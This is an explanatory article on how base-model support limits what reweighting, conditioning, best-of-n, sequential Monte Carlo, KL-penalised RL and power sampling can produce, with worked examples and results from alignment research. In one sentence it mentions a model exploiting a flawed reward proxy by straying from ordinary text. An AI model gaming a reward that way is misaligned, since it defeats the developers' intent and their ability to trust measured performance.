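# Base-model support as a ceiling on what reweighting and conditioning can produce

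## Base models, reweighting and conditioning

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Developers align a model by getting it to produce the text people want and avoid the text they don't. Some methods retrain the model. Many others leave its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) unchanged and alter only which of its outputs reach the user or how often each one does. This second approach is usually called test-time alignment, which *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes as using extra computation during generation to favour high-scoring responses.

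Selecting among a model's outputs without changing its weights can make a rare output common, but it cannot produce an output to which the model assigns probability zero. The outputs with probability above zero are the model's support, which sets a ceiling on what selection can produce. Even within the support, an output with a very small probability may take millions of samples to find. Researchers disagree about how much the ceiling matters.

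### Where the probabilities come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list for OpenAI's *gpt oss*, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 201,088 entries. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, including a special marker that ends the text. The probability of a whole text y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of these next-token probabilities:

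p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × p(end | y₁ … yₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula with a careful treatment of the end marker. This care is needed because some sets of next-token rules assign some probability to texts that never end, as the textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) warns. Deployed systems cap output length, so this problem does not affect what follows.

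Because the formula is a product, a single zero among the factors gives the whole text probability zero. Any single long text is also very improbable. If a model gives probability 0.9 to every token of a thousand-token answer, the answer has a probability below one in 10⁴⁵. The model may still be able to answer the question, because what usually matters is the total probability of a kind of output, such as all the correct proofs of a theorem, summed over the enormous number of ways to write one. Effective support is the set of outputs, or kinds of output, that are probable enough to appear within a stated number of samples.

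Developers first set these probabilities by pretraining, in which they adjust the weights so that the model gives a high probability to each successive token of a very large body of text (trillions of tokens for gpt oss). The resulting model continues text in the manner of its sources, including their insults and falsehoods. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further phases, together called post-training. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, lists two common ones: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates demonstrations of helpful conversation, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

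Here, "base model" means the fixed model that supplies the outputs for selection, although the term often refers to a model fresh from pretraining. This model may already have had some post-training. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), for example, starts from a model after supervised fine-tuning. The ceiling depends on which model is used as the base.

### Reweighting, with an example

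Reweighting a base model means multiplying its probability for each output by a non-negative weight, then rescaling the results so they add up to one. Conditioning is the special case in which every weight is zero or one, so only outputs with a certain property remain. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. Any text with a curse word gets weight zero and all other text gets weight one, so the clean texts keep their relative probabilities.

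Often the developer has a score for each output, called the reward r(y), instead of a yes or no. The reward-tilted distribution weights each output by exp(r(y)/β), where β is a positive number the developer picks. A smaller β means a stronger tilt.

Suppose that a user asks for a proof of some theorem, and pretend that only four replies exist.

| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Conditioned on a reward of at least 1 | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
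|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Proof with a gap | 0.30 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Complete proof | 0.10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Short, elegant proof | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 1 the four weights are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82, 0.74 and 0, which add up to about 2.15, and dividing by that total gives the fifth column. The elegant proof has the largest weight, but its probability stays at zero because its base probability is zero. At β = 0.1 the complete proof has more than 99.9% of the probability and the elegant one still has none. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives the general result that, as the tilt grows without limit, reweighting becomes plain reward maximisation, but only over the support of the reference model.

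Unlike a base probability of zero, a very small one can become large under reweighting. If the elegant proof has a base probability of one in a billion, a tilt with β = 1 raises it only to about nine in a billion, but a tilt with β = 0.05 raises it to 83%. These figures describe the target distribution. A method that works by sampling from the base model would still need around a billion draws to produce the elegant proof once.

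### Why a KL penalty leads to the tilted distribution

The exponential weight may look arbitrary. It comes out of reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm samples outputs from the model, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. When the reward stands for human preferences, developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The standard measure of drift is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a new distribution q and a base distribution p it is

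KL(q ‖ p) = sum over all y of q(y) × log( q(y) / p(y) )

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence is infinite if q gives any probability to an output that has zero probability under p. In the table, the divergence from the base model is 0.30 nats for β = 1 and 1.06 nats for β = 0.5.

The penalised objective is then

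J(q) = (average reward under q) − β × KL(q ‖ p)

Write t for the reward-tilted distribution, so that t(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, for every output in the support,

r(y) = β × log( t(y) / p(y) ) + β × log Z

Now put this expression for the reward into J. The terms in log p cancel, which leaves

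J(q) = β × log Z − β × KL(q ‖ t)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals t, so the reward-tilted distribution t is the only optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives this result in much the same way. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) stresses that the last line is an exact identity, so a trained model's shortfall from the best possible score is exactly β times its divergence from t.

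With β = 1 and the values in the table, leaving the base model unchanged gives an average reward of 0.50 and no penalty, for a score of 0.50. Always giving the complete proof gives a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, for a score of −0.30. The tilted distribution scores 0.77. Any distribution that gives the elegant proof nonzero probability scores minus infinity.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same optimum by another route and explicitly states the assumption that the trained model puts no probability where the reference model has none. Fan also notes that practical algorithms optimise stand-ins for J and may not reach its optimum. A real training run can therefore produce a model that the formula does not describe.

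### The Bayesian reading

Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution, multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, and rescales to get a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley pointed out that the reward-tilted distribution has exactly this form, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. In their appendix they take rewards that are never above zero, so that exp(r(y)) can be a probability. If r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then the tilted distribution with β = 1 is what the base model would write, given that the text is inoffensive. Conditioning is the extreme case, with a reward of zero for acceptable texts and minus infinity for the rest. A possibility with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the evidence, so no reward can give any probability to an output outside the base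 model's support.

Korbak and colleagues wanted this reading to replace one in which alignment is the search for the highest reward. Without the KL penalty, the optimal distribution puts all its probability on the single highest-reward output, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and they cite losses of fluency and diversity in tasks from translation to code generation. They insist that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, so flaws in either are not the root cause. A collapsed model's probabilities are no longer a usable measure of its uncertainty. They add that reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates, while methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well, and they infer that the good results come from minimising the divergence.

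A fair reply is that if one output really is the best, there is nothing wrong with a model that always gives it, and a developer who wants ten different answers can reward variety directly. For a sum with one right answer, this seems like common sense. The case for keeping a whole distribution is much stronger for open-ended writing, or where the reward is a flawed proxy that a model could exploit by straying far from ordinary text.

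 Put plainly, the reply holds for arithmetic and is weak for fiction.

A KL penalty does not guarantee variety either. It preserves diversity when β is moderate, but much less reliably when β is tiny. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, observe that when β is small, the tilted distribution is itself close to collapse. At their example value of β = 0.001, a reward gap of only 0.01 multiplies the relative probability of two outputs by about 22,000. When two outputs have equal rewards, the ratio between their probabilities stays as it was in the base model, however small β gets. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees with Korbak and colleagues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, which the penalty only opposes. When rewards only mark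 answers right or wrong, every distribution over correct answers earns the same reward, and *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the dynamics of training.

The more durable part of the Bayesian reading is its distinction between choosing the target distribution, which Korbak and colleagues call modelling, and producing outputs from it, which they call inference. A developer can do inference by retraining the weights or by sampling from the unchanged base model. The simplest sampling method is to discard unacceptable outputs and draw again.

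### Three methods and a yardstick

Best-of-n draws n outputs from the base model and keeps the one that a reward model or checking program scores highest. It requires only the ability to sample and score outputs, not access to the weights.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) extends many partial outputs in parallel and weights them at each step. To focus computation on the partial outputs that look likely to end well, it copies those and drops the rest.

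Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the model's weights using a reward from a program that checks whether each answer is right. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to train reasoning models. With a KL penalty, its optimum is again the reward-tilted distribution, and *SAGE* (2026) links this to "limited exploration within the reference support".

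Researchers often compare such methods by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample from a model has a 1% chance of being correct on every problem in a set, the model's expected pass@1 is 1% and its expected pass@100 is about 63%.

### Three attitudes to the ceiling

One view is that the ceiling set by base-model support hardly matters. This view rests on the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability, while alignment only selects how the model uses them. If that is right, the base model already gives good outputs a reasonable probability, and alignment mostly needs to select them.

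A less relaxed view is that training must overcome the ceiling set by the base model's support. If a base model almost never proves a hard theorem, sampling from it is a poor way to find a proof, so on this view developers should change the model until it can feasibly produce one.

The remaining view is that the ceiling is a safety feature. If a base model gives harmful behaviour little or no probability, a method that can only reweight its outputs has little or nothing harmful to amplify, whereas training that adds new abilities might also create new dangers.

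## The case that the base model sets a ceiling

In its strict form the ceiling is a theorem, and the proof takes one line. Let p(y) be the base model's probability for an output y, and let w(y) be its weight, a finite number that is never negative. Reweighting gives

q(y) = p(y) × w(y) / Z, where Z = sum over all y of p(y) × w(y)

If p(y) is zero, its product with any weight is zero, so q(y) is zero too. The same argument applies to conditioning, where every weight is zero or one. If no output in the support has the required property, then Z is zero and no conditioned distribution exists. A program that kept drawing outputs until it found a suitable one would never stop.

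Best-of-n never computes Z, but it returns one of its n draws, so it can't return an output of probability zero. The chance that y appears in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − p(y))ⁿ, which is at most n × p(y), so best-of-n can multiply the probability of any single output by at most n. For the theorem request in the earlier table, best-of-4 with a perfect scorer returns the complete proof about 34% of the time, up from 10%, and still never returns the elegant one.

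SMC copies partial outputs as it goes, but copying only duplicates text that has already been drawn. If SMC draws each token from the base model's next-token probabilities, it can't produce a text y for which p(y) is zero, because at least one factor in the product for y is zero and the corresponding token is never drawn at that point. Some versions of SMC draw tokens from a different distribution, called the proposal, and correct for this by multiplying each weight by the ratio of the base probability to the proposal probability, so a text that the base model rules out ends up with weight zero.

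The argument doesn't depend on writing from left to right. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies SMC to diffusion models, which refine a whole image or text over many steps. It keeps the base model fixed and targets a reward-tilted distribution over sequences of steps. The argument carries over to diffusion models that produce text because the base probability of such a sequence is again a product with one factor per step.

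### Almost nothing has probability zero

The trouble with the theorem is that language models hardly ever assign a probability of zero. The last operation in computing next-token probabilities is the softmax, which turns a score zᵢ for each token into

exp(zᵢ) / (sum over all tokens j of exp(zⱼ))

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has a positive probability after every prefix, and so does every finite text. The exact support of a language model is therefore more or less everything that anyone could type. A computer will round a token's probability down to zero if its score is roughly 100 below the highest score, but only because of the limits of its number format.

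Training also discourages the model from giving any word zero probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that the training loss for an observed word is minus the logarithm of its probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The model therefore learns to give even unlikely words some probability. The paper treats the model as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a small, nearly uniform smoothing component. This is an idealisation, but if it is roughly right, much of the exact support comes from the smoothing, so knowing that a text lies in the support is almost no evidence of what the model can do.

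A further problem is that "reweighting" turns out to cover everything. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, write a fine-tuned model f in terms of its base model p as

f(y) = p(y) × exp( log( f(y) / p(y) ) )

The base probabilities cancel, so the identity holds for any two models as long as p(y) is positive, even if f was not derived from p. For example, it holds between a weak old model and a new one that proves hard theorems at the first attempt, though some of the weights are astronomically large. Saying that training "merely reweights" the base model therefore doesn't rule out any outcome of training, unless the claim also limits the size of the weights or accounts for how hard they are to find.

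The softmax also prevents fine-tuning alone from guaranteeing that a forbidden output never appears. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025) observe in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that standard fine-tuning never brings any token's probability to exactly zero, so every text that was possible before fine-tuning remains possible afterwards, even if it becomes rare.

### Where decoding creates real zeros

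Exact zeros do appear at the decoding stage, where software turns the model's probabilities into text. Many systems truncate the distribution at each step, which means they keep some tokens, set the probabilities of all others to zero, and rescale what remains to add up to one. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) lists the common rules. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.95. Min-p keeps every token with at least a set fraction of the most probable token's probability, and ε-sampling keeps every token whose probability is above a fixed cutoff.

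Truncation can remove sensible text. When a document opens with "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. Hewitt and colleagues note that top-p at 0.95 then leaves "Trump" as the only possible next word. A text's probability is the product of its word probabilities, so any document that opens with "Donald" and continues with another word, such as "Duck", now has probability zero. The strict theorem applies in full here, and no reward, however large, can raise that probability. But the user can switch truncation off, so this ceiling comes from a decoding setting and not from what the base model has learned.

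Masks also set some probabilities to zero. A developer who wants no swearing can remove swear words from the allowed tokens at every step. This enforces the ban, but Kim and colleagues show that the result generally differs from conditioning. Suppose a reply opens with "Honestly" or "Thanks", each with probability 0.5, and a swear word follows "Honestly" 90% of the time but never follows "Thanks". Conditioning on a clean reply keeps 0.05 of the original probability for "Honestly" and 0.5 for "Thanks", so after rescaling, "Honestly" opens only 9% of replies. The mask takes effect only after the opening is chosen, so "Honestly" still opens half of replies. The two methods have the same support but assign very different probabilities within it.

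A cap on output length also gives probability zero to every longer text, including any argument that the model cannot express within the cap. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give the example of a search through ten million numbers. A program for the search takes a few dozen tokens, but reasoning through it in prose, one number at a time, would exceed any practical limit.

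### Which questions are within reach

Exact zeros are mostly not an issue, so the substantive claim is about effective support. Papers on sampling methods often assume this support. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), for instance, begins with a reference model that can produce high-reward responses "by chance". How well such a method works then depends on how small that chance is.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, make this precise for questions with checkable answers. They accept the softmax point and use a threshold ε instead. The accessible set of a model p is

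A_ε(p) = the questions for which p's total probability of a correct response reaches ε

An earlier version of the paper applied the threshold (for example, one in 10,000) to each response separately. Since any single long text is very improbable, nearly all long solutions would have fallen below the threshold. Adding up the probabilities of all the correct responses avoids this problem.

Sampling can show that a question is in the accessible set, but not that its success probability is zero. If 8,192 independent attempts all fail, that probability could still be as high as about 0.00037 at 95% confidence.

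The revised paper then works out what reweighting does when the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Let c be the base model's total probability of being correct, and let s = 1/β be the strength of the tilt. (Wu and colleagues call this strength β, the reverse of the convention used here.) The tilt multiplies every correct response by eˢ and every wrong one by 1. The total is then 1 − c + eˢc, and the new probability of being correct is

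c′ = eˢc / (1 − c + eˢc)

With c = 0.1 and s = log 9 (β of about 0.46), the correct responses have total weight 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 and the wrong ones still have 0.9, so the model is now correct half the time.

The tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, 9/1.8 = 5. Suppose the original 0.1 probability of a correct response was split between a routine proof at 0.08 and an unusual one at 0.02. The tilt raises these to 0.40 and 0.10, and an infinitely strong tilt would raise them to 0.80 and 0.20. The ratio stays at four to one, as it always does between outputs with equal rewards.

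Equivalently, the tilt multiplies the odds of being correct by eˢ. Raising a one-in-a-million chance to even odds takes a strength s of about 13.8, or a β of about 0.07. These values describe the target distribution, not how hard it is to sample from it.

Wu and colleagues prove that, among all the distributions that reach a given rate of correct answers, this tilt has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. In the example, the divergence is 0.51 nats. They also show that under exact reweighting of this kind, c′ is never smaller than c, so expected pass@k cannot fall for any k and the accessible set cannot shrink. With the threshold at 0.01 and the same tilt, a question with c = 0.002 rises to about 0.018 and enters the set, while a question with c at one in a billion stays far outside. Both questions have correct answers in the exact support, so the exact version of the claim does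 not distinguish between them.

Wu and colleagues report that at large sampling budgets, the questions only the base model solves outnumber those only the RLVR model solves. The leash metaphor does not account for this net loss, because exact reweighting towards correct answers cannot cause it, so the cause must be something other than the ceiling. The experiments also used top-p sampling at 0.95, so they compared truncated versions of the models.

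The earlier version of the paper claimed, as a theorem, that RLVR always lowers entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The numbers above give a counterexample if there is one correct response and one wrong one. Raising the correct response's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the entropy from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. The revised paper gives the same example. Reweighting can therefore spread out a model's outputs when correct answers are rare, though it concentrates them when correct answers are already common.

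### Text that nobody has written

A base model's support includes text that was not in its training data. Models routinely assign a reasonable probability to sentences that have never been written, and in 2026 some of those sentences were proofs of results that mathematicians had not found.

One stark example involves 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula built from three-part clauses. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted this with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal research version of Claude, the company's language model, found the core algorithm in 14 million tokens of output with no human input, and no training text contained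 a refutation it could have copied. The result also has a formal proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step.

This settles the question about the training data but shows less about support. The exact support already contained every proof, written or unwritten, so the result adds nothing there. For effective support, it shows that one trained model had a workable chance of success when it searched at length. It does not show what chance the same model had just after pretraining, so it cannot settle how much of the ability came from later training.

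The result was also not a single draw from a fixed distribution. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a comparable search in detail. A research version of Claude was working on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a function tied to the prime numbers equals zero. It raised the proven minimum share of zeros in the predicted place from 41.6% to 67.2%, though it did not prove the hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas all failed. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and checked one another's work. Two subagents developed the key ideas, while thirty others tried to develop new ideas and got nowhere. Whenever a subagent read a script's output, its context changed, and so did its distribution over what to write next.

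### Tools and second models

Lin and Xu prove this effect of tools formally. They imagine a random oracle, a black box that returns m random bits for each new query and the same bits whenever that query is repeated. A model that can query the box gets the correct bits every time, while a model without access can only guess, and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For 256 bits, the length of a common cryptographic hash, a guess succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. So for a suitable threshold, some solutions are inside the effective support of the model with the tool but outside that of the model alone.

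A tool seems to replace one base distribution with another, although Lin and Xu conclude that tools break the ceiling. The tool supplies information that the model lacked, but the model and tool together have a ceiling of their own, because they will almost never get the right answer if the model almost never writes the right query.

A second model that writes hints into the context changes the base distribution, just as a tool does, but one that only scores finished outputs leaves that distribution, and therefore the ceiling, unchanged.

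Mitchell and colleagues propose an intermediate method. They divide a small fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities by those of the same model before fine-tuning, then use this ratio to reweight a large base model. When asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, the small tuned model gives the wrong place. The large base model contains the facts but does not reliably answer the question. Combining them produces the right city. This is still a reweighting of the large model, but it discards no samples, because the weights are available before each token is drawn. A small base probability makes many samples necessary mainly when the score is available only after the output is complete.

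### Prompting is not conditioning on the result

In one narrow sense, prompting is a form of conditioning. If the base distribution is over whole documents, prompting restricts it to documents that begin with the prompt. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model generates text from left to right and can continue from the prompt.

Conditioning on a property of the reply is different from prompting for it. An instruction to write a story with a happy ending selects documents that begin with that instruction, and some of them end badly. Kim and colleagues study this task with stories that open negatively and must end positively. Sampling from the base model and discarding every failure gives the exact conditioned distribution, but it is slow when successes are rare. Prompting only approximates that distribution, and in their experiments it produced less varied stories than exact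 sampling would.

They also prove that an efficient token-by-token model cannot always reproduce a base model's filtered output, unless P equals NP, meaning that every puzzle with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. Suppose a base model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a filter quickly checks each text and keeps only those in which the solution is right. A model that produced exactly the filtered texts would write only solvable puzzles, so we could use its probabilities to tell which puzzles have solutions. The new 3-SAT algorithm is consistent with this result because a running time of 2^o(n) can still outgrow every polynomial.

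A prompt can move the ceiling, but conditioning cannot. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examines families of solutions that models rarely begin after RLVR. Supplying only the opening operation often led models to produce solutions from these families again. When the researchers inserted such an opening into the model's own failed attempts, 17.6% of the continuations were valid, with no change to the weights.

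Effective support therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. If any prompt is allowed, the ceiling disappears, because a prompt that contains a finished proof and asks for a copy makes almost any proof likely. But that proof came from whoever wrote the prompt, so anyone making a claim about what a base model can produce has to hold the prompt fixed or count the work of finding a better one.

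## The case that the ceiling is high enough because alignment is superficial

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, while alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users" (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026). If so, a base model already writes good answers often enough for us to select them, and the ceiling hardly matters.

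The original evidence was that turning a pretrained model into an assistant takes very little. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one on 1,000 examples, and it then followed instructions well. Lin and colleagues (2024) got a pretrained model to follow instructions without any tuning. Their method, Urial, puts an explanation of the task and a few examples in the prompt. They also found that alignment often changes which stylistic tokens a model picks. Other researchers showed that developers can fine-tune a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, with less than 1% as many parameters as the model.

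These results were hard to interpret together. A thousand examples, a prompt and a small adapter all sound like modest interventions, but nobody had a common unit for comparing them, and "knowledge" and "format" had no agreed definitions. Critics could therefore read the hypothesis as a stronger claim than its supporters intended and refute that claim instead.

### Measuring superficiality in bits

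Vergara-Browne and colleagues supply a common unit. In their framework, a task T is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a score δ is

C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

The conditional complexity, C(T, δ | M), is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use the weights of a model M, which don't count toward its length. A program that solves 90% of grade-school maths problems would presumably be very long if written from scratch, but might need only a few lines if it could call a language model. In these terms, the hypothesis is that for many useful tasks, C(T, δ) is large and C(T, δ | M) is small.

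Their programs are Python scripts, and standard software libraries don't add to the length. The length includes the script and any data bundled with it, such as a prompt, training examples or adapter weights. The researchers measure prompts and examples by how small the model could compress them, so a text adds about −log₂ p(text) bits, where p(text) is its probability under the model. The work of finding the program isn't counted.

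They ran this on three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the unadapted models score between 2.6% and 29.6%. Olmo3 32B reaches 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) and 78.4% with one of 151 kilobytes. Much larger programs do not substantially improve on that. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raise Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, all three models need slightly over 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores, still far less than the terabytes of data used in pretraining.

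Prompts give the best results among the shortest programs, training examples in the middle range, and adapters among the longest.

The same method can measure what post-training adds. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needs a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and one of about 25 million bits on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely change its scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach it by several orders of magnitude.

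That is decent evidence for the hypothesis, but it has two weaknesses. The measured lengths are only upper bounds, because an undiscovered shorter program could always exist. They can show that a task is superficial but not that it isn't, so the drop after post-training might partly reflect a poor search on the pretrained model. Both models' post-training also included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the drop.

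SmolLM3 also fits the hypothesis badly. Its pretrained version keeps improving on GSM8K until the added program reaches about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is about the size of the model itself, which has three billion parameters at 16 bits each. Even then it reaches only 58.4%, against 82.8% for the post-trained version. In these experiments, post-training gave SmolLM3 something that none of the tested programs could add to the pretrained weights.

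The restated hypothesis is also hard to refute. It requires a "relatively small" program and a "relatively high" score, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set a cutoff for either, for the fair reason that any cutoff would be arbitrary. Two readers can therefore look at the same curve and disagree about whether alignment is superficial because they disagree about whether 151 kilobytes is small.

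### Sharpening a model with its own probabilities

Prompts and fine-tuning both bring in something from outside the model. A purer test would use nothing except the base model's own probabilities. The power distribution does this. It raises the probability of every complete output to a power α greater than one and rescales:

q(y) = p(y)^α / (sum over all outputs y′ of p(y′)^α)

Raising the base model's probabilities p(y) to a power α > 1 and renormalising makes the outputs it already favours more likely and the rest less likely. Since p(y)^α = p(y) × p(y)^(α−1), this is a reweighting in which the weight comes from the model itself. Tomihari and Sato (2026) point out in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that the result is also a reward-tilted distribution. If the reward is log p(y), the tilt exp(reward/β) multiplies p(y) by p(y)^(1/β), so α = 1 +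 1/β.

This is easy to confuse with low-temperature sampling, a standard setting that raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales at every step. Suppose a reply can open with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (probability 0.4). Six equally likely continuations follow A, and only one follows B. Each complete reply starting with A therefore has probability 0.1, and the one starting with B has probability 0.4.

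With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and B a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so 69% of replies open with A. The power distribution instead squares the probability of each complete reply. A's six replies contribute 6 × 0.1² = 0.06 and B's one reply contributes 0.4² = 0.16, so 73% of replies open with B.

| First token | Base model | Low temperature, α = 2 | Power, α = 2 | Low temperature, α = 4 | Power, α = 4 |
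|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 69% | 27% | 84% | 2% |
| B | 40% | 31% | 73% | 16% | 98% |

In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) express the difference as a correction factor. Low-temperature sampling weights each next token by its probability raised to α. The power distribution multiplies that weight by the sum of the probabilities of all the token's possible continuations, each also raised to α. In the example, this factor is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6 for A and 1 for B. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real model, because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Tomihari and Sato prove that a method that adjusts only next-token probabilities, with no information about what might follow, cannot in general match the power distribution.

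Whether B is the better choice depends on what the replies contain. A might begin a rambling guess that could end in six ways, while B begins a calculation with one outcome. In that case, it helps that the power distribution favors B. But A's six continuations might instead be six wordings of the correct proof, while B begins a common mistake. Squaring the probabilities then cuts accuracy from 60% to 27%. Tomihari and Sato's analysis implies that a small increase in α raises accuracy if correct texts have a higher average log-probability than wrong ones under the current power distribution, and lowers it if their average is lower.

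### How far sampling alone gets

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) found that this condition seems to hold often enough to be useful. Their sampler uses Metropolis–Hastings, a method for drawing from distributions with too many possible outcomes to sum over. After writing each block of 192 tokens, it makes ten attempts to revise the text so far. Each attempt regenerates everything after a randomly chosen point, then accepts or rejects the new version based on the probabilities of both versions. Given enough attempts, the sampler's outputs would follow the power distribution.

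They set α to 4 and compared the results with those from the same models trained on maths problems using GRPO, a standard RLVR algorithm. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained with a focus on mathematics. MATH500 consists of competition problems, HumanEval of short programming tasks and GPQA of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
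|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling uses no training, examples or answer checker, yet it comes close to reinforcement learning on maths and beats it on programming, which the GRPO training run did not cover. This is the best evidence that the ceiling is high enough, because everything in the third row comes from a fixed distribution. Power sampling generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

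Low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gains on MATH500, and it requires no extra compute. Much of the apparent gap between a base model and a trained one therefore comes from sampling the base model at its default temperature. If anything, this supports the hypothesis that alignment is superficial, though it makes power sampling less impressive.

One of Karan and Du's most dramatic results deserves less weight. On HumanEval, power sampling beats GRPO by almost 60 points with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. But GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so it was a weak baseline. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct had also already been instruction-tuned, so its results provide little evidence about pretraining.

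Those three benchmarks test reasoning. Karan and Du also tried AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests general helpfulness and is much closer to what Zhou and colleagues meant by alignment. An automated judge compares each response with one from GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model. Power sampling raises the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 7.1% to 8.6%. This is higher than the maths-trained version's 7.6%, but the model still loses more than nine in ten comparisons. Sharpening a pretrained model evidently doesn't make it a good assistant, probably because the texts it assigns the highest probability are typical of its training data, most of which was not written by helpful assistants.

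### Faster samplers and a sceptical test

Several groups have since made the sampling faster. Ji and colleagues estimate the correction factor directly. At each step they take eight candidate continuations, sample eight short futures for each, and weight the candidates by the resulting estimates. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this takes 0.22 minutes per prompt instead of 2.5, and accuracy is slightly higher, at 75.8%. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sample Where You Struggle* that most tokens in a chain of reasoning are nearly certain, so there is little point in regenerating them. Their sampler skips high-confidence blocks and concentrates on the uncertain points, which makes it up to 12.6 times faster than the original at similar accuracy.

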